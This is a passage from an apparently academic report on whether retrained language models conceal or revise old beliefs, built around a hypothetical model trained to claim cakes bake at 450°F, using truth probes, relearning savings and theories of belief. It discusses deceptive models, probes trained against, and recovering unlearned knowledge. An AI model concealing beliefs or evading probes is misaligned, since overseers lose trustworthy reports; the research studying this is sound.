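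Dingeto's definition also misses some cases of suppression. A cake model could keep 350°F in a form that no prompt can reach and only further training brings back. Dingeto's standard would count that as erasure, although it might still be suppression. The definition is still useful because it ties the claim that a model is concealing something to a test that other people can repeat. A successful prompt settles that claim, but a claim of erasure is always provisional because someone may later find a prompt that works.

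### One truth direction or several

All these probes rely on a direction in activation space that separates true items from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein required such a representation to work uniformly across subjects, and reported some weak evidence that it doesn't. If the cake model represents truth about cooking differently from truth about geography, a probe trained on cities could be wrong about cakes even if the model is hiding nothing.

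Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two unusual kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer, whether correct or incorrect, to agree with a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

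Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of truth together, and it worked on every one of them. A general truth direction therefore exists, and the failure of probes trained on a single kind to find it doesn't show that the model has several unconnected notions of truth. The researchers also found more specific directions. After they removed the most general directions from the activations, other directions were still accurate for one subject and close to guessing for the rest. They hypothesize that directions of every degree of generality coexist, from one that covers all subjects to others that cover only one.

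They could predict how well a probe would carry over from one subject to another by comparing the two probes' directions, $w_A$ and $w_B$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ records how the activations vary in the test data. Including $\Sigma$ discounts directions in which the activations hardly vary, because differences there can't affect the probe's decisions. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Researchers could use it on the cake model by training one probe on cities and another on cooking facts that the retraining left alone. If the two directions were far apart, they would have little reason to trust the city probe's verdict on cakes.

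*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth probes are reliable mainly when the model recalls a fact, and unreliable when it has to compute intermediate results to judge a statement. Their reliability also depends on the layer probed and on whether the prompt asks the model to assess correctness. A probe might therefore be reliable on "cakes bake at 450°F" but not on a claim about a bakery's maintenance costs, although the second claim would reveal more about whether the new belief had spread.

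### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Finding information in the activations doesn't show that the model relies on it, so Herrmann and Levinstein added their use condition. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. They trained probes on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model adds to, and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour, which supports use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data had a direction that worked across subjects, so uniformity depended partly on how the researchers trained the probe. The results were best for individual heads.

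Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs by some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays the right role. But the models are only moderately coherent, which weakens the case. If a probe indicates that a model represents a claim as true but not some of its logical equivalents, the question of what the model believes may have no clear answer, even before anyone retrains it.

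A probe can also be accurate without finding a direction that the model uses. In Jayabahu's game, one probe perfectly separated truth from the expected answer, but pushing the deceptive Gemma's activations along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A larger push had more effect on another model, but it may only have favoured one answer over the other. Ying and colleagues saw the same contrast between accuracy and use in Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing along most of the subject-specific directions made the model slightly more confident in correct answers to factual questions, whereas pushing along the general direction made it slightly less confident. A general direction might be a blend of the specific ones, which a probe can detect but the model doesn't use.

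Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found a direction in models' activations that the models use but that doesn't correspond to what they know. They asked models for things like a politician born in New York City, and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton, that the same model contradicted when asked separately where that person was born. They then let the model continue its answer to see whether it would retract it. Llama 3.1 8B retracted only 26% of these wrong answers, and two other models retracted 11% to 13%.

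The probe results suggest that the model represented its answer as correct, rather than representing it as wrong and not saying so. The probe's score just after the answer predicted poorly whether the answer was correct, but predicted well whether the model would retract it. When Yang and Jia pushed the activations towards "incorrect", the models retracted over 70% of their answers, right and wrong alike. When they pushed towards "correct", retractions almost stopped. Yang and Jia call what the probe detects a momentary belief, which can contradict knowledge that the same model shows when answering another question.

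This result makes it harder to draw conclusions about the cake model from a probe. If the probe classifies 450°F as true just after the model has said it, the model may be committed to that answer for the moment and still have 350°F available for other purposes. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports something similar in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers fitted a probe after the model's first answer and left it unchanged while the user replied. The probe's output followed whichever answer the model kept. A researcher would therefore need to run the same probe on the cake model in several settings, including before it has mentioned a temperature and while it is writing oven code. The results would fill in an access table for the network's activations, to compare with the one for its behaviour.

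## What relearning experiments show

A relearning test, unlike a probe, changes a network's weights. The idea is that if the network relearns an answer unusually fast, some trace of it must have been there already. Psychologists drew this inference about people long before researchers applied it to networks.

### The effort that memory saves

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. In a monograph of 1885, he measured how much he had retained by the effort he saved the second time:

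$$S = \frac{L - R}{L},$$

where $L$ is the effort of learning the list originally and $R$ is the effort of relearning it. If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 13 minutes to relearn the next day, the savings are (20 − 13)/20 = 0.35. Savings can be well above zero in someone who can't recite a single syllable, so they can reveal memories that a test of recall misses.

Another advantage of the savings measure is that it doesn't depend on how strongly the learner first encoded the material, or on how long the learning and relearning took. Murre and Chessa (2022) prove this in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, without assuming any particular theory of memory.

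The formula is harder to apply to a language model. Ebbinghaus could time his first session with a list, but the cake model learned 350°F from scattered recipes during pre-training, and nobody can count the steps that took. Even if they could, $L$ would be the wrong comparison. Suppose learning 350°F took the equivalent of 1,000 training steps and relearning it takes 50, so the savings seem to be 95%. A model that had read everything except the temperature for cakes would already know a lot about ovens, and might learn the answer in 60 steps. Replacing $L$ with 60 gives savings of (60 − 50)/60, or about 17%, so most of the apparent memory was general knowledge of baking.

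The control also needs the same assertion training as the cake model, because a network that has learned to say 450°F has to unlearn that answer before it can give another. Suppose the cake model takes 80 steps to return to 350°F and the untouched control takes 60. The cake model's savings against that control would be negative. If a control that had also learned to say 450°F took 120 steps, the savings would be (120 − 80)/120, or a third.

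Such a control is prohibitively expensive for a large model, so *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) instead uses facts that no model can know. They come from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark that consists of questions about invented authors, and all ten language models tested scored 0% on it. For the cake model, researchers could invent a pastry, teach the model to bake it at one temperature and then at another, and see whether the model takes longer to learn the second temperature than to return to 350°F for cakes. This compares two facts in one model instead of one fact in two models, so the pastry would have to be about as easy to learn as the cake.

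Even with a control, researchers can draw the wrong conclusion if they test too few phrasings. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), some unlearned models matched a model that had never learned the facts, but only on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases, they differed from it by 2.82 nats on average (a nat is a unit of log-probability), in the direction of still knowing the facts. Methods that trained directly against the unwanted answers mostly suppressed the phrasings they trained on. Methods that changed the weights more directly also caused forgetting on other phrasings, but damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

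### Undoing the edit

In a large network, researchers can't see whether the weights still contain a fact, so they can't check whether a relearning test gives the right answer. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough that their weights can be interpreted directly. Each network had two layers and learned a logical rule about on-off inputs. For example, one rule was true if at least one of four groups of four inputs was entirely on. After training, the first layer's weights show which groups each neuron detects, so researchers can treat each group as one piece of knowledge.

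Kodama and colleagues made the networks forget one group while still recognising the others. They used three methods, which were reversing the training on that group (gradient ascent), subtracting the weight change that extra training on the group would produce (a task vector), and training another network to imitate the first without showing it that group (distillation). They then trained each network further, for up to 60 epochs, and counted the epochs, or passes through the data, until it recognised the forgotten group 80% of the time.

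| Method of forgetting | Change in the weights' pattern (0 = same, 1 = unrelated) | Retrained on the forgotten group | Retrained on all groups | Retrained on the other groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 epochs | Not recovered | Not recovered |

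The distilled network is close to a control that never knew the group, since it learned only from the other groups and its weights do not resemble the original's. Compared with this network, the savings were (17 − 7)/17, or 59%, after gradient ascent and 41% after the task vector. Ren and colleagues class both methods as aiming to remove knowledge, yet both left the original pattern almost untouched. The distilled network is an imperfect control, however. Kodama and colleagues suggest that it had arranged its neurons around the other groups, leaving little room for another, which could have slowed its learning for reasons unrelated to memory.

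The last column of the table shows that many networks recovered the forgotten group without seeing an example of it. Two explanations seemed possible. The edit might have been so slight that almost any disturbance would undo it, or training on the other groups might push the weights back the way they had come, because the groups share parts of the network. To decide, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in the weights: $d_0$, the change between the original network and the edited one, and $d_f$, the change during the later training. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

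$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert},$$

the parallel part as a share of the whole. For the task vector, the average share was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every condition, including training on unrelated groups. With groups of four inputs, movement in a random direction would give about 0.42 on average. So recovery ran almost entirely along the line of the edit. The measure ignores which way the weights moved along that line, but the return of the forgotten group suggests that they moved back. It also doesn't show whether they went all the way.

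In these networks, relearning mostly reversed an edit. This is good evidence of suppression in the sense that the old structure had survived under a small change, but the speed of recovery also depends partly on how small that change was. Researchers could run the same comparison on the cake model by subtracting its old weights from its new ones. If the training that brings back 350°F reverses the weight changes from the assertion training, the old encoding is probably still there. If the weights move in some other direction, the model may be learning 350°F again. Two unrelated changes to billions of weights would have almost no direction in common, so even a modest overlap would be informative.

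### A feature behind a threshold

How much a network recovers also depends on which of its parameters can change. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs all 16, so the features have to overlap. In the main experiments, two features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions, so erasing B's direction would have erased A's as well.

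Samanta and colleagues trained the network to stop reporting B while still reporting everything else. The output for B is a score plus a constant called a bias, or zero if that sum is negative. Training pushed the sum below zero for almost every input. Restoring only that bias to its old value raised the AUROC for detecting B from 0.505, close to guessing, to 0.815. The recovery was incomplete. With a cut-off that gave about 1% false alarms, the network detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

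A different change to the output replaced negative scores with their absolute values. This raised B's values but recovered nothing, since the network then reported B most strongly when A was present. Relearning tests can fail in the same way. If further training made the cake model say 350°F for pizza and bread as well, it would again give the right answer for cakes, but without the knowledge that distinguishes cakes from other things.

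These results came from networks whose first layer could not change. When Samanta and colleagues let it train at the same rate as the rest of the network, the strength of B's signal in the four hidden numbers fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.501). The signal still fell to 0.0025 when they trained only the 15 other outputs, so the loss didn't come from training against B. It stayed at 0.2000 when they set B to zero in the inputs. B was interfering with the reconstruction of the other features, so the network improved by shrinking B's signal.

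Something similar might happen to a retrained language model, although Samanta and colleagues don't claim to have shown that large networks behave like their small one. Suppose that assertion training left 350°F intact but unexpressed, and developers then trained the cake model on unrelated work for months. The old answer could fade because it was no longer useful. A relearning test just after the assertion training might then find large savings, and the same test a year later might find none. Both results could be correct, because the network would have changed between the tests.

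### Forgotten names and the form of a question

Researchers working on language models have mostly studied whether unlearning is secure. In 2024, Deeb and Roger had models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. According to the abstract, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. In one case, training on chemistry questions brought back answers about business. The 88% figure is for facts learned in pre-training, and the abstract notes that facts added by later fine-tuning may be easier to remove. The cake model learned 350°F in pre-training, so that fact may be among the harder ones to remove.

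Researchers first attributed such recoveries to retraining on related text, so that text about Harry Potter would bring back forgotten passages of Harry Potter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that the experiments behind this explanation had given some topics more training steps than others. When every text got the same number of steps and was scored by its best result during training, related text lost most of its advantage. For Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well.

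The researchers then tested another explanation on TOFU. They took a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then trained it on one of two sets of text and asked it for the ten authors' full names. For example, one question was who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the correct answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The first set was on the same topic and contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second set shared only the syntax of the test questions, and its questions were about the full names of different authors.

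The text that was similar only in syntax restored the forgotten names more effectively than the text on the same topic, with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the text with the same syntax restored names within a few updates, while the text on the same topic restored none, however long the training went on. This is surprising because only the text on the same topic contained the forgotten name, which appeared throughout it. The restored names must have come from the weights, because they were absent from the text with the same syntax, invented names are nearly impossible to guess, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it gave the full name exactly.

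The unlearning seems to have mainly damaged the model's tendency to answer questions of a certain form, which would be one row in an access table. Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning made the forgotten names much harder to bring back, which supports this interpretation.

Assertion training that always used the same kind of question might be just as shallow. Researchers could train the cake model on the correct oven temperatures for bread and biscuits, without mentioning cakes, and see whether 350°F returned. But 350°F is common in recipes, so a model that had never known the answer for cakes might guess it. Testing such a model as a control is therefore more important here than it was for TOFU, where recovering a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is much better evidence of memory.

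### Whether a trace is a belief

Suppose a relearning test on the cake model gives the best possible result, with the right controls, savings of 60%, and weights that retrace their path. That result shows that some trace of 350°F was in the network before the test began. It doesn't establish that the network believed cakes bake at 350°F, because the test shows what the network would become after more training. Someone with that belief is disposed to say so and to set the oven accordingly, whereas a cake model that uses 450°F for everything is only disposed to acquire those dispositions through more training.

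In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Schwitzgebel distinguishes believing something from being disposed to believe it, though the border is fuzzy. His example uses the rule that a number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows the rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But most people don't believe this about 112 before they do the sum. They are only disposed to believe it.

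The comparison with the cake model is imperfect because someone doing the sum for the first time isn't recovering a belief. The model once answered 350°F, and its past training explains why it now learns the answer so quickly, which makes relearning look more like remembering. Some philosophers hold that a person remembers an event only if her past experience of it helps to produce her present representation of it, perhaps with a prompt. But a relearner's past can also help in this way, if only a little. Lai (2024) defends a gradualist view in *Relearning and remembering*, on which the two differ by degree. Lai's subject is memory of events, but on a similar view of memory for facts, a model with 60% savings would be partly remembering and partly learning.

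Schwitzgebel's case of a fading memory illustrates how a belief can change gradually. As Ludwig describes it in *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, a set of lecture slides on Schwitzgebel's paper, a student believes that Mengzi, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BCE, debates his opponent Gaozi in passage 6A1 of the book named after Mengzi. Over the decades she forgets the name, the content of the debate and its place in the book at different rates, and needs more and more help to recall any of them. In the abstract of *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel calls the difficulty of describing such gradual change the Problem of Indiscrete Belief.

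A representationalist can answer that the student still has the representation but has become less able to retrieve it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say much the same about fading memories. Ludwig summarizes two replies from Schwitzgebel. First, unless people never lose any representation, this one must disappear at some moment, and representationalists have trouble saying when. Second, if the student sincerely says that she has no idea whom Mengzi debated, and can hardly ever recall the answer, a surviving representation is a poor reason to insist that she still believes it.

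Savings bear on both replies. The representationalist's claim that something is still there would be hard to test with recall alone, but relearning can test it. If the student relearned the passage in a third of the time that a newcomer needed, the claim would have passed a test that it could have failed. As for the moment of disappearance, a gradual decline in savings doesn't refute the view that representations are discrete. Savings could fall smoothly from 60% to nothing even if every item in memory were either present or absent, because a memory of 6A1 has many parts and the average would decline as she lost them one at a time.

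Savings in relearning don't help the representationalist answer the second reply, because a representation has to play a certain role to count as a belief. In Kodama and colleagues' edited networks, the weights for the forgotten group were almost unchanged, yet the network did not respond to the group at all. A representationalist could describe the same weights either as a stored belief that the network can't reach or as a leftover that stopped being a belief when it stopped doing anything. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, draws on cognitive psychology to argue that people have no stored beliefs if having a belief requires a special relation to a mental representation.

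For a dispositionalist, a model that would use 450°F for cakes under any prompt doesn't believe 350°F is correct, however fast it would relearn it. Fast relearning is evidence against the claim that training removed 350°F. It supports the claim that the model is suppressing a belief only if we also have a theory on which a trace that doesn't affect the model's behaviour is a belief, or evidence that the trace does affect it.

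### When a probe says erased and relearning disagrees

Suppose Dingeto's recognition probe finds nothing in an unlearned model, and no prompt, password or trigger brings the answers back. Dingeto would class the answers as erased. If the model then relearns them in 40 steps while a control needs 60, the probe and the relearning test seem to contradict each other.

A probe and a relearning test don't have to agree, because they measure different things. The probe reads the activations that the present weights produce, and the relearning test measures how little the weights need to change before they produce something else. After gradient ascent, Kodama and colleagues' networks failed to recognise the forgotten group, and a user would have been right to say that the ability had gone. But the weights had barely changed, and seven epochs of retraining restored the ability. Dingeto's definition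 of erasure allows for this.

Some disagreements arise because the probe missed something. In Samanta and colleagues' network, after B's signal had shrunk, a linear probe performed close to chance (an AUROC of 0.508). A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected B with an AUROC of 0.718. The remaining signal was fragile, since adding a little random noise to the hidden activations reduced the second probe to chance as well.

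A probe can also fail because someone has trained the network against it. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, fitted probes that distinguish passages a language model has memorised, such as the opening of a software licence, from paraphrases that it hasn't. They tested each probe on a passage that wasn't used to fit it. When they trained networks to close the gap that the probe measures, its accuracy fell below chance, towards zero. Such a probe still separates the two groups, like Jayabahu's reversed truth probe, though an auditor might mistake the result for erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is larger. This inflates the scores of useless probes, so they compare the result with the scores of probes fitted to shuffled labels. In one of their models, one shuffled probe in twenty reached about 0.93.

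Rupa and Andy also removed the direction that the probe reads from the activations at one layer of an unmodified model. The probe's advantage at that layer dropped from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages almost as well as before. This showed, without any relearning, that a probe's score can fall sharply when the model has lost almost nothing. Conversely, in a small network that had learned one sentence, five published unlearning methods stopped the recitation but left the probe's accuracy at 1.000.

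Relearning is only one way to recover a lost answer, and other methods don't always give the same result as relearning or as each other. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three language models, then tried to recover the lost knowledge in four ways that involved no further training. A model's activations cluster tightly when it answers questions about subjects it knows, so they compared the results with a measure of how scattered the activations were. Models with more scattered activations tended to recover less when given examples in the prompt (a correlation of about −0.5). Different internal measures best predicted recovery by other methods, and the direction of the relationship varied with the method. A model's old knowledge can therefore be easy to recover by one method and hard to recover by another, and a savings score measures only how easily it is recovered by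 relearning.

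## How to rule when the evidence disagrees

A behavioural test, a probe and a relearning test can each give a clear result on the cake model and still support different conclusions. Suppose researchers have run all three with the right controls and recorded each result as yes or no. The behavioural test shows whether the model uses 450°F in other work, such as oven code and repair estimates, as well as in its answers to direct questions. The probe shows whether "cakes bake at 350°F" is still classified as true, and the relearning test shows whether 350°F comes back quickly under further training. These results can combine in eight ways.

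### Eight patterns of evidence

In every row of the table below, the model answers a direct question with 450°F. In rows where 450°F doesn't guide its other work, 350°F does. The verdicts are this report's own applications of each theory of belief to each pattern, and no defender of those theories has endorsed them.

| 450°F guides other work | Probe reads 350°F as true | 350°F returns quickly | Representationalist | Dispositionalist | Interpretationist |
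|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suppressed if an idle trace is a belief, revised if not | Revised | Revised |
| Yes | Yes | No | Suppressed if the probe has found a belief, revised if not | Revised | Revised |
| Yes | No | Yes | Suppressed if an unreachable trace is a belief, revised if not | Revised | Revised |
| Yes | No | No | Revised | Revised | Revised |
| No | Yes | Yes | Suppressed | Suppressed or in-between | Suppressed |
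| No | Yes | No | Suppressed | Suppressed or in-between | Suppressed |
| No | No | Yes | Suppressed | Suppressed or in-between | Suppressed |
| No | No | No | Suppressed if the network stores 350°F, neither if it works the figure out each time | Suppressed or in-between | Suppressed |

The last two columns depend only on behaviour. For a dispositionalist or an interpretationist, a probe gives at most a hint about untested behaviour, and a relearning test describes a network that the extra training has changed.

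A representationalist needs all three findings. In the top three rows, some representation of 350°F seems to remain, but it has no effect on the model's answers, code or estimates. Representationalism doesn't specify how much effect a representation must have to count as a belief, so its verdict on those rows is split.

The second row looks odd, since a network whose activations still mark 350°F as true ought to relearn it easily. The probe may have picked up what most bakers think, which a model can represent without believing it. Or the assertion training may have left a habit of saying 450°F that is too strong for the new training to remove easily.

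In the bottom four rows, the model's answers conflict with its actions. An interpretationist can attribute the answers to a wish to give the responses that training rewarded. A dispositionalist will call the case "suppressed" if the model answers 450°F only to questions like those in its training, and "in-between" if it argues for 450°F as widely and earnestly as Juliet, the professor, argues for equality.

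The assumption about 350°F matters most in the last row. A model might answer 450°F when asked how hot to bake a cake but not use the temperature anywhere else, leaving it blank in code and ignoring it in estimates. If the probe and the relearning test find nothing either, the model has lost the old belief and learned only a sentence in its place. It isn't concealing 350°F on any of the three theories, and it has at most a small part of a belief in 450°F.

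Real models are also less tidy than the table. The model with two laws of gravity used the false law to solve problems but rejected it when looking for errors, so "does the new claim guide its other work?" has no plain yes or no answer. A return can also be more or less quick. Somebody has to decide where to draw these lines before using the table, and that is part of the difficulty.

### When every way of sharpening the word agrees

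Words such as "tall" and "child" have clear cases and borderline ones, and their meanings don't set a sharp line between the two. Supervaluationism holds that a sentence containing such words is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making them precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) gave the theory its classic form. One of its examples is an invented word, "nice", which applies to whole numbers greater than 15 and does not apply to those less than 13. The definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. Anyone who completes it may count 14 as nice or not, but must still count 20 as nice, because excluding 20 would change the word's meaning. So "20 is nice" is true, while "14 is nice" is neither true nor false.

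We can apply the same rule to "believes", treating each theory of belief as one way of making the word precise. "The model has revised its belief" is determinately true in only one row, where 450°F guides everything the model does and neither the probe nor further training finds any sign of 350°F. It is determinately false in the bottom half of the table, because on every theory a model that still bakes at 350°F hasn't replaced that belief with 450°F. "The model is suppressing its old belief" is determinately true there only if the dispositionalist accepts the excuse for the model's answers, and in the last row the network must also store 350°F. A researcher may therefore know that a model hasn't changed its belief without knowing whether it is concealing one.

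Each model in the top three rows is either suppressing its old belief or has revised it, but there is no fact about which. Fine's example of a blob of colour on the border between pink and red shows how this is possible. "The blob is pink" is neither true nor false, and neither is "the blob is red", but "the blob is pink or red" is true because the blob falls on one side of the line wherever you draw it. Similarly, on all the theories, these models believe 450°F, and the theories differ only over whether the models also still have the old belief. However we make "believes" precise, they either still have it or don't, so "the model is suppressing its old belief or has revised it" is true even though neither half is.

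Some philosophers find this kind of truth hollow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a supervaluationist will assert that some day was the last day of a person's childhood, then add that there was no such day. A developer who told a regulator "the model is either hiding its old belief or has changed it" would mislead in the same way, because the regulator would ask which and expect an answer.

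Even this weaker claim can fail for some models in the bottom half. If dispositionalism required a believer to have a fixed number of the relevant dispositions, a model that argues for 450°F but programmes 350°F might have too few to believe either. Tumulty, in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, criticises the assumption that whenever we fail at one cognitive activity, we must succeed at a different one. A model that fails to act on its own answer need not have succeeded at hiding something or at changing its mind.

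A committed representationalist will object that dispositionalism is false, not another permissible way of using the word "believes". If she is right, the disagreement between the columns shows only that some philosophers are mistaken, just as disagreement over a fossil's age doesn't make that age indeterminate.

One answer to this comes from W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford entry describes John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. Quine thought that "the same person" might mean the same body or the same memories, and that past usage couldn't settle which, because the two had always gone together. What people sincerely say, what they do and what they can recall also go together most of the time, so speakers have rarely had to decide which of these the word "believes" refers to. Retraining can separate them. The second answer doesn't depend on Quine.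 Even if representationalism is the only theory left, it gives conflicting answers in the top three rows until its defenders decide how much an idle trace would have to do to count as a belief.

Fine has since changed his view. According to the Stanford entry, he now holds that nothing is a borderline case on its own, only in relation to a range of cases. Suppose a series of cake models is trained on 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 40,000 false documents. The first believes 350°F, the last may well believe 450°F, and no extra batch of 100 seems to make the difference. On Fine's later view, we have to suspend judgement somewhere along the series, but we don't have to do so at any particular model. If he is right, it is safer to say that the series has no sharp boundary than to say that there is no fact about what a certain model believes.

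### Three policies

Somebody may still have to write down what the model believes. One policy is to always go by one kind of evidence. Behaviour is the best candidate, and *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) argues for it rather than just stipulating it. The paper's example is Daniel, a graduate student who passionately maintains that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as well-paid ones. He tips generously and argues with his right-wing uncle. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and when he tells someone clearing tables at a diner that the job is as valuable as writing philosophy, it sounds false to both of them.

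On an intellectualist view, Daniel believes what he sincerely endorses. Schwitzgebel thinks we should instead use "belief" for the most important thing the word could plausibly name, which is how someone acts and reacts in general, and use "judgment" for what Daniel says on reflection. He adds that intellectualism lets people think too well of themselves, since they need only consult their opinions to find out what they believe. Developers could flatter themselves in a similar way if they treated a retrained answer as proof of a retrained belief.

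Putting behaviour first can miss things, because tests cover only what somebody thought to test. A model that uses 450°F everywhere might go back to 350°F after a customer fine-tunes it on a few hundred bread recipes, and a verdict of "revised" doesn't reflect that risk. Under this policy, though, a researcher can still report that the model will revert easily, without calling what it reverts to a belief. Other orders of priority are worse. A probe can track the answer a model is expected to give, as Jayabahu's did. And if returning quickly to an answer under training were enough for belief, a model would believe things it had never come across but could learn in a few steps.

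A second policy is to choose the classification that suits our purpose. Schwitzgebel calls a case "antecedently open" if the facts don't settle how to classify it. You are a person and a coffee mug isn't, but a hypothetical conscious robot might be classified either way, and there our interests can properly guide the choice. He also points out that we attribute beliefs both to report what someone would say and to predict and explain what she will do. If you believe that class starts at 2 pm, you will both say so and turn up then, so we don't need to specify which use we mean, but we do with Daniel and with many retrained models.

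Someone checking whether training has removed 350°F as a model's baking temperature for cakes should examine the weights, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. Someone judging whether the model is honest should consider what it can use while it answers, since a trace it can't reach doesn't make its answer a lie. If a model uses 450°F everywhere, a probe finds no trace of 350°F, and the model relearns 350°F in a few steps, it passes the honesty check despite failing the removal check.

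An honesty check done afterwards may not show what the model believed earlier, because the added question changes the model's state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a study that questioned a model about a secret value afterwards and took the reading as the belief it had held all along. The reading may show only what the model favours at the time of the check. If you ask the cake model which temperature it really had in mind and a probe then finds 350°F, the question may have produced that figure.

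The purpose of a ruling determines which question we ask, but the evidence still determines the answer. This limits how far a company accused of releasing a dishonest model could clear itself by choosing a convenient purpose. The Stanford entry mentions Delia Graff Fara's view that vague words depend on interests, as "weed" does. Dandelions are weeds to someone with a lawn and a crop to a farmer who makes wine from them, but the farmer's interests don't change how many dandelions are in the field. The choice of purpose also matters only in open cases. If a model has revised its belief according to every theory, no purpose can make it count as concealing the old one.

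Even so, a company could run both checks and publish only the more flattering result. The entry gives the example of a professor who accepts both "judgment" and "judgement" but scolds students who switch between them in one essay. Researchers could likewise state their purpose before running the tests and include it in the claim. For example, "350°F did not return within 1,000 steps of training" is harder to misuse than "the model no longer believes 350°F".

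The third policy is to report the contexts instead of a single verdict. Researchers would publish the model's access table with the probe and relearning results. Schwitzgebel supports this in a note, where he says that flatly stating that someone believes both P and not-P would baffle the listener, so a clear speaker has to add in which respects the person acts as if P and in which as if not-P. After that, it is hard to see what the word "believes" adds.

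But a regulator has to approve a model or refuse it, and a table alone doesn't settle which. A developer could also use a table to avoid the word "lying". Courts face a similar problem in borderline cases. The Stanford entry reports Hrafn Asgeirsson's view that a judge can't tell better than anyone else whether such a case *is* drunk driving, but may be better placed to say whether it *should count* as drunk driving, given what the legislators intended. A regulator could likewise decide what counts as removal. People could then criticize this as a decision, and nobody could present it as a discovery about the network.

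A table covers only the contexts somebody has tried, whereas a single belief, where there is one, also predicts what will happen in new ones. Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden degree of belief predicted much of what capable models said and chose, and replacing it with a table would lose that predictive power. So it makes sense to fit a single belief first and see how well it predicts new answers. Researchers should give up the single verdict only if a table does better, and they need to consider the purpose only if someone then needs a decision.

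### When to say that there is no fact

Calling a case "indeterminate" can be an excuse for poor measurement, because another method may settle what the first one couldn't. In the Stanford entry's example, a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can work out his body mass index and then consult a chart of weight for height. Detectives were stuck when a murder suspect had an identical twin until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. Better measurement could probably settle much of the disagreement about retrained models. For example, if a probe trained on facts about cities conflicts with the oven code, a better probe may remove the conflict.

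One way to check is to imagine that everyone in the dispute has the model's output for every prompt, all its activations, and the full course of any further training. If the dispute would then end, the question was only underdetermined. The last row of the table contains such a question, whether the network stores 350°F or derives it from other information about baking. Better experiments could answer it, though that may be hard.

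The top three rows are different because further experiments would not settle them. In the first, for example, everyone could agree that the model contains a representation of 350°F, that it affects nothing the model does, and that 50 steps of training would bring it back into use. They would still disagree about whether it is a belief.

Disagreement between two ways of sharpening "believes" isn't quite enough to show that there is no fact about what the network believes, because one of them may misuse the word. An acceptable sharpening has to get the clear cases right, just as any acceptable way of completing the definition of "nice" has to count 20 as nice. The proposal that a network believes whatever it would learn quickly fails this test, because it credits the network with beliefs about things it has never come across. To say there is no fact, one needs at least two sharpenings that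 pass this kind of test and still disagree after all the findings are in.

The claim is also of limited use as an excuse, because whoever makes it has to give up other claims. According to the Stanford entry, if you concede that your ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you concede that you don't know that it is seaworthy. A developer who says there is no fact about whether her model still believes 350°F rules out both the claim that it has changed its mind and the claim that it hasn't, so she can't then advertise it as honest about ovens.

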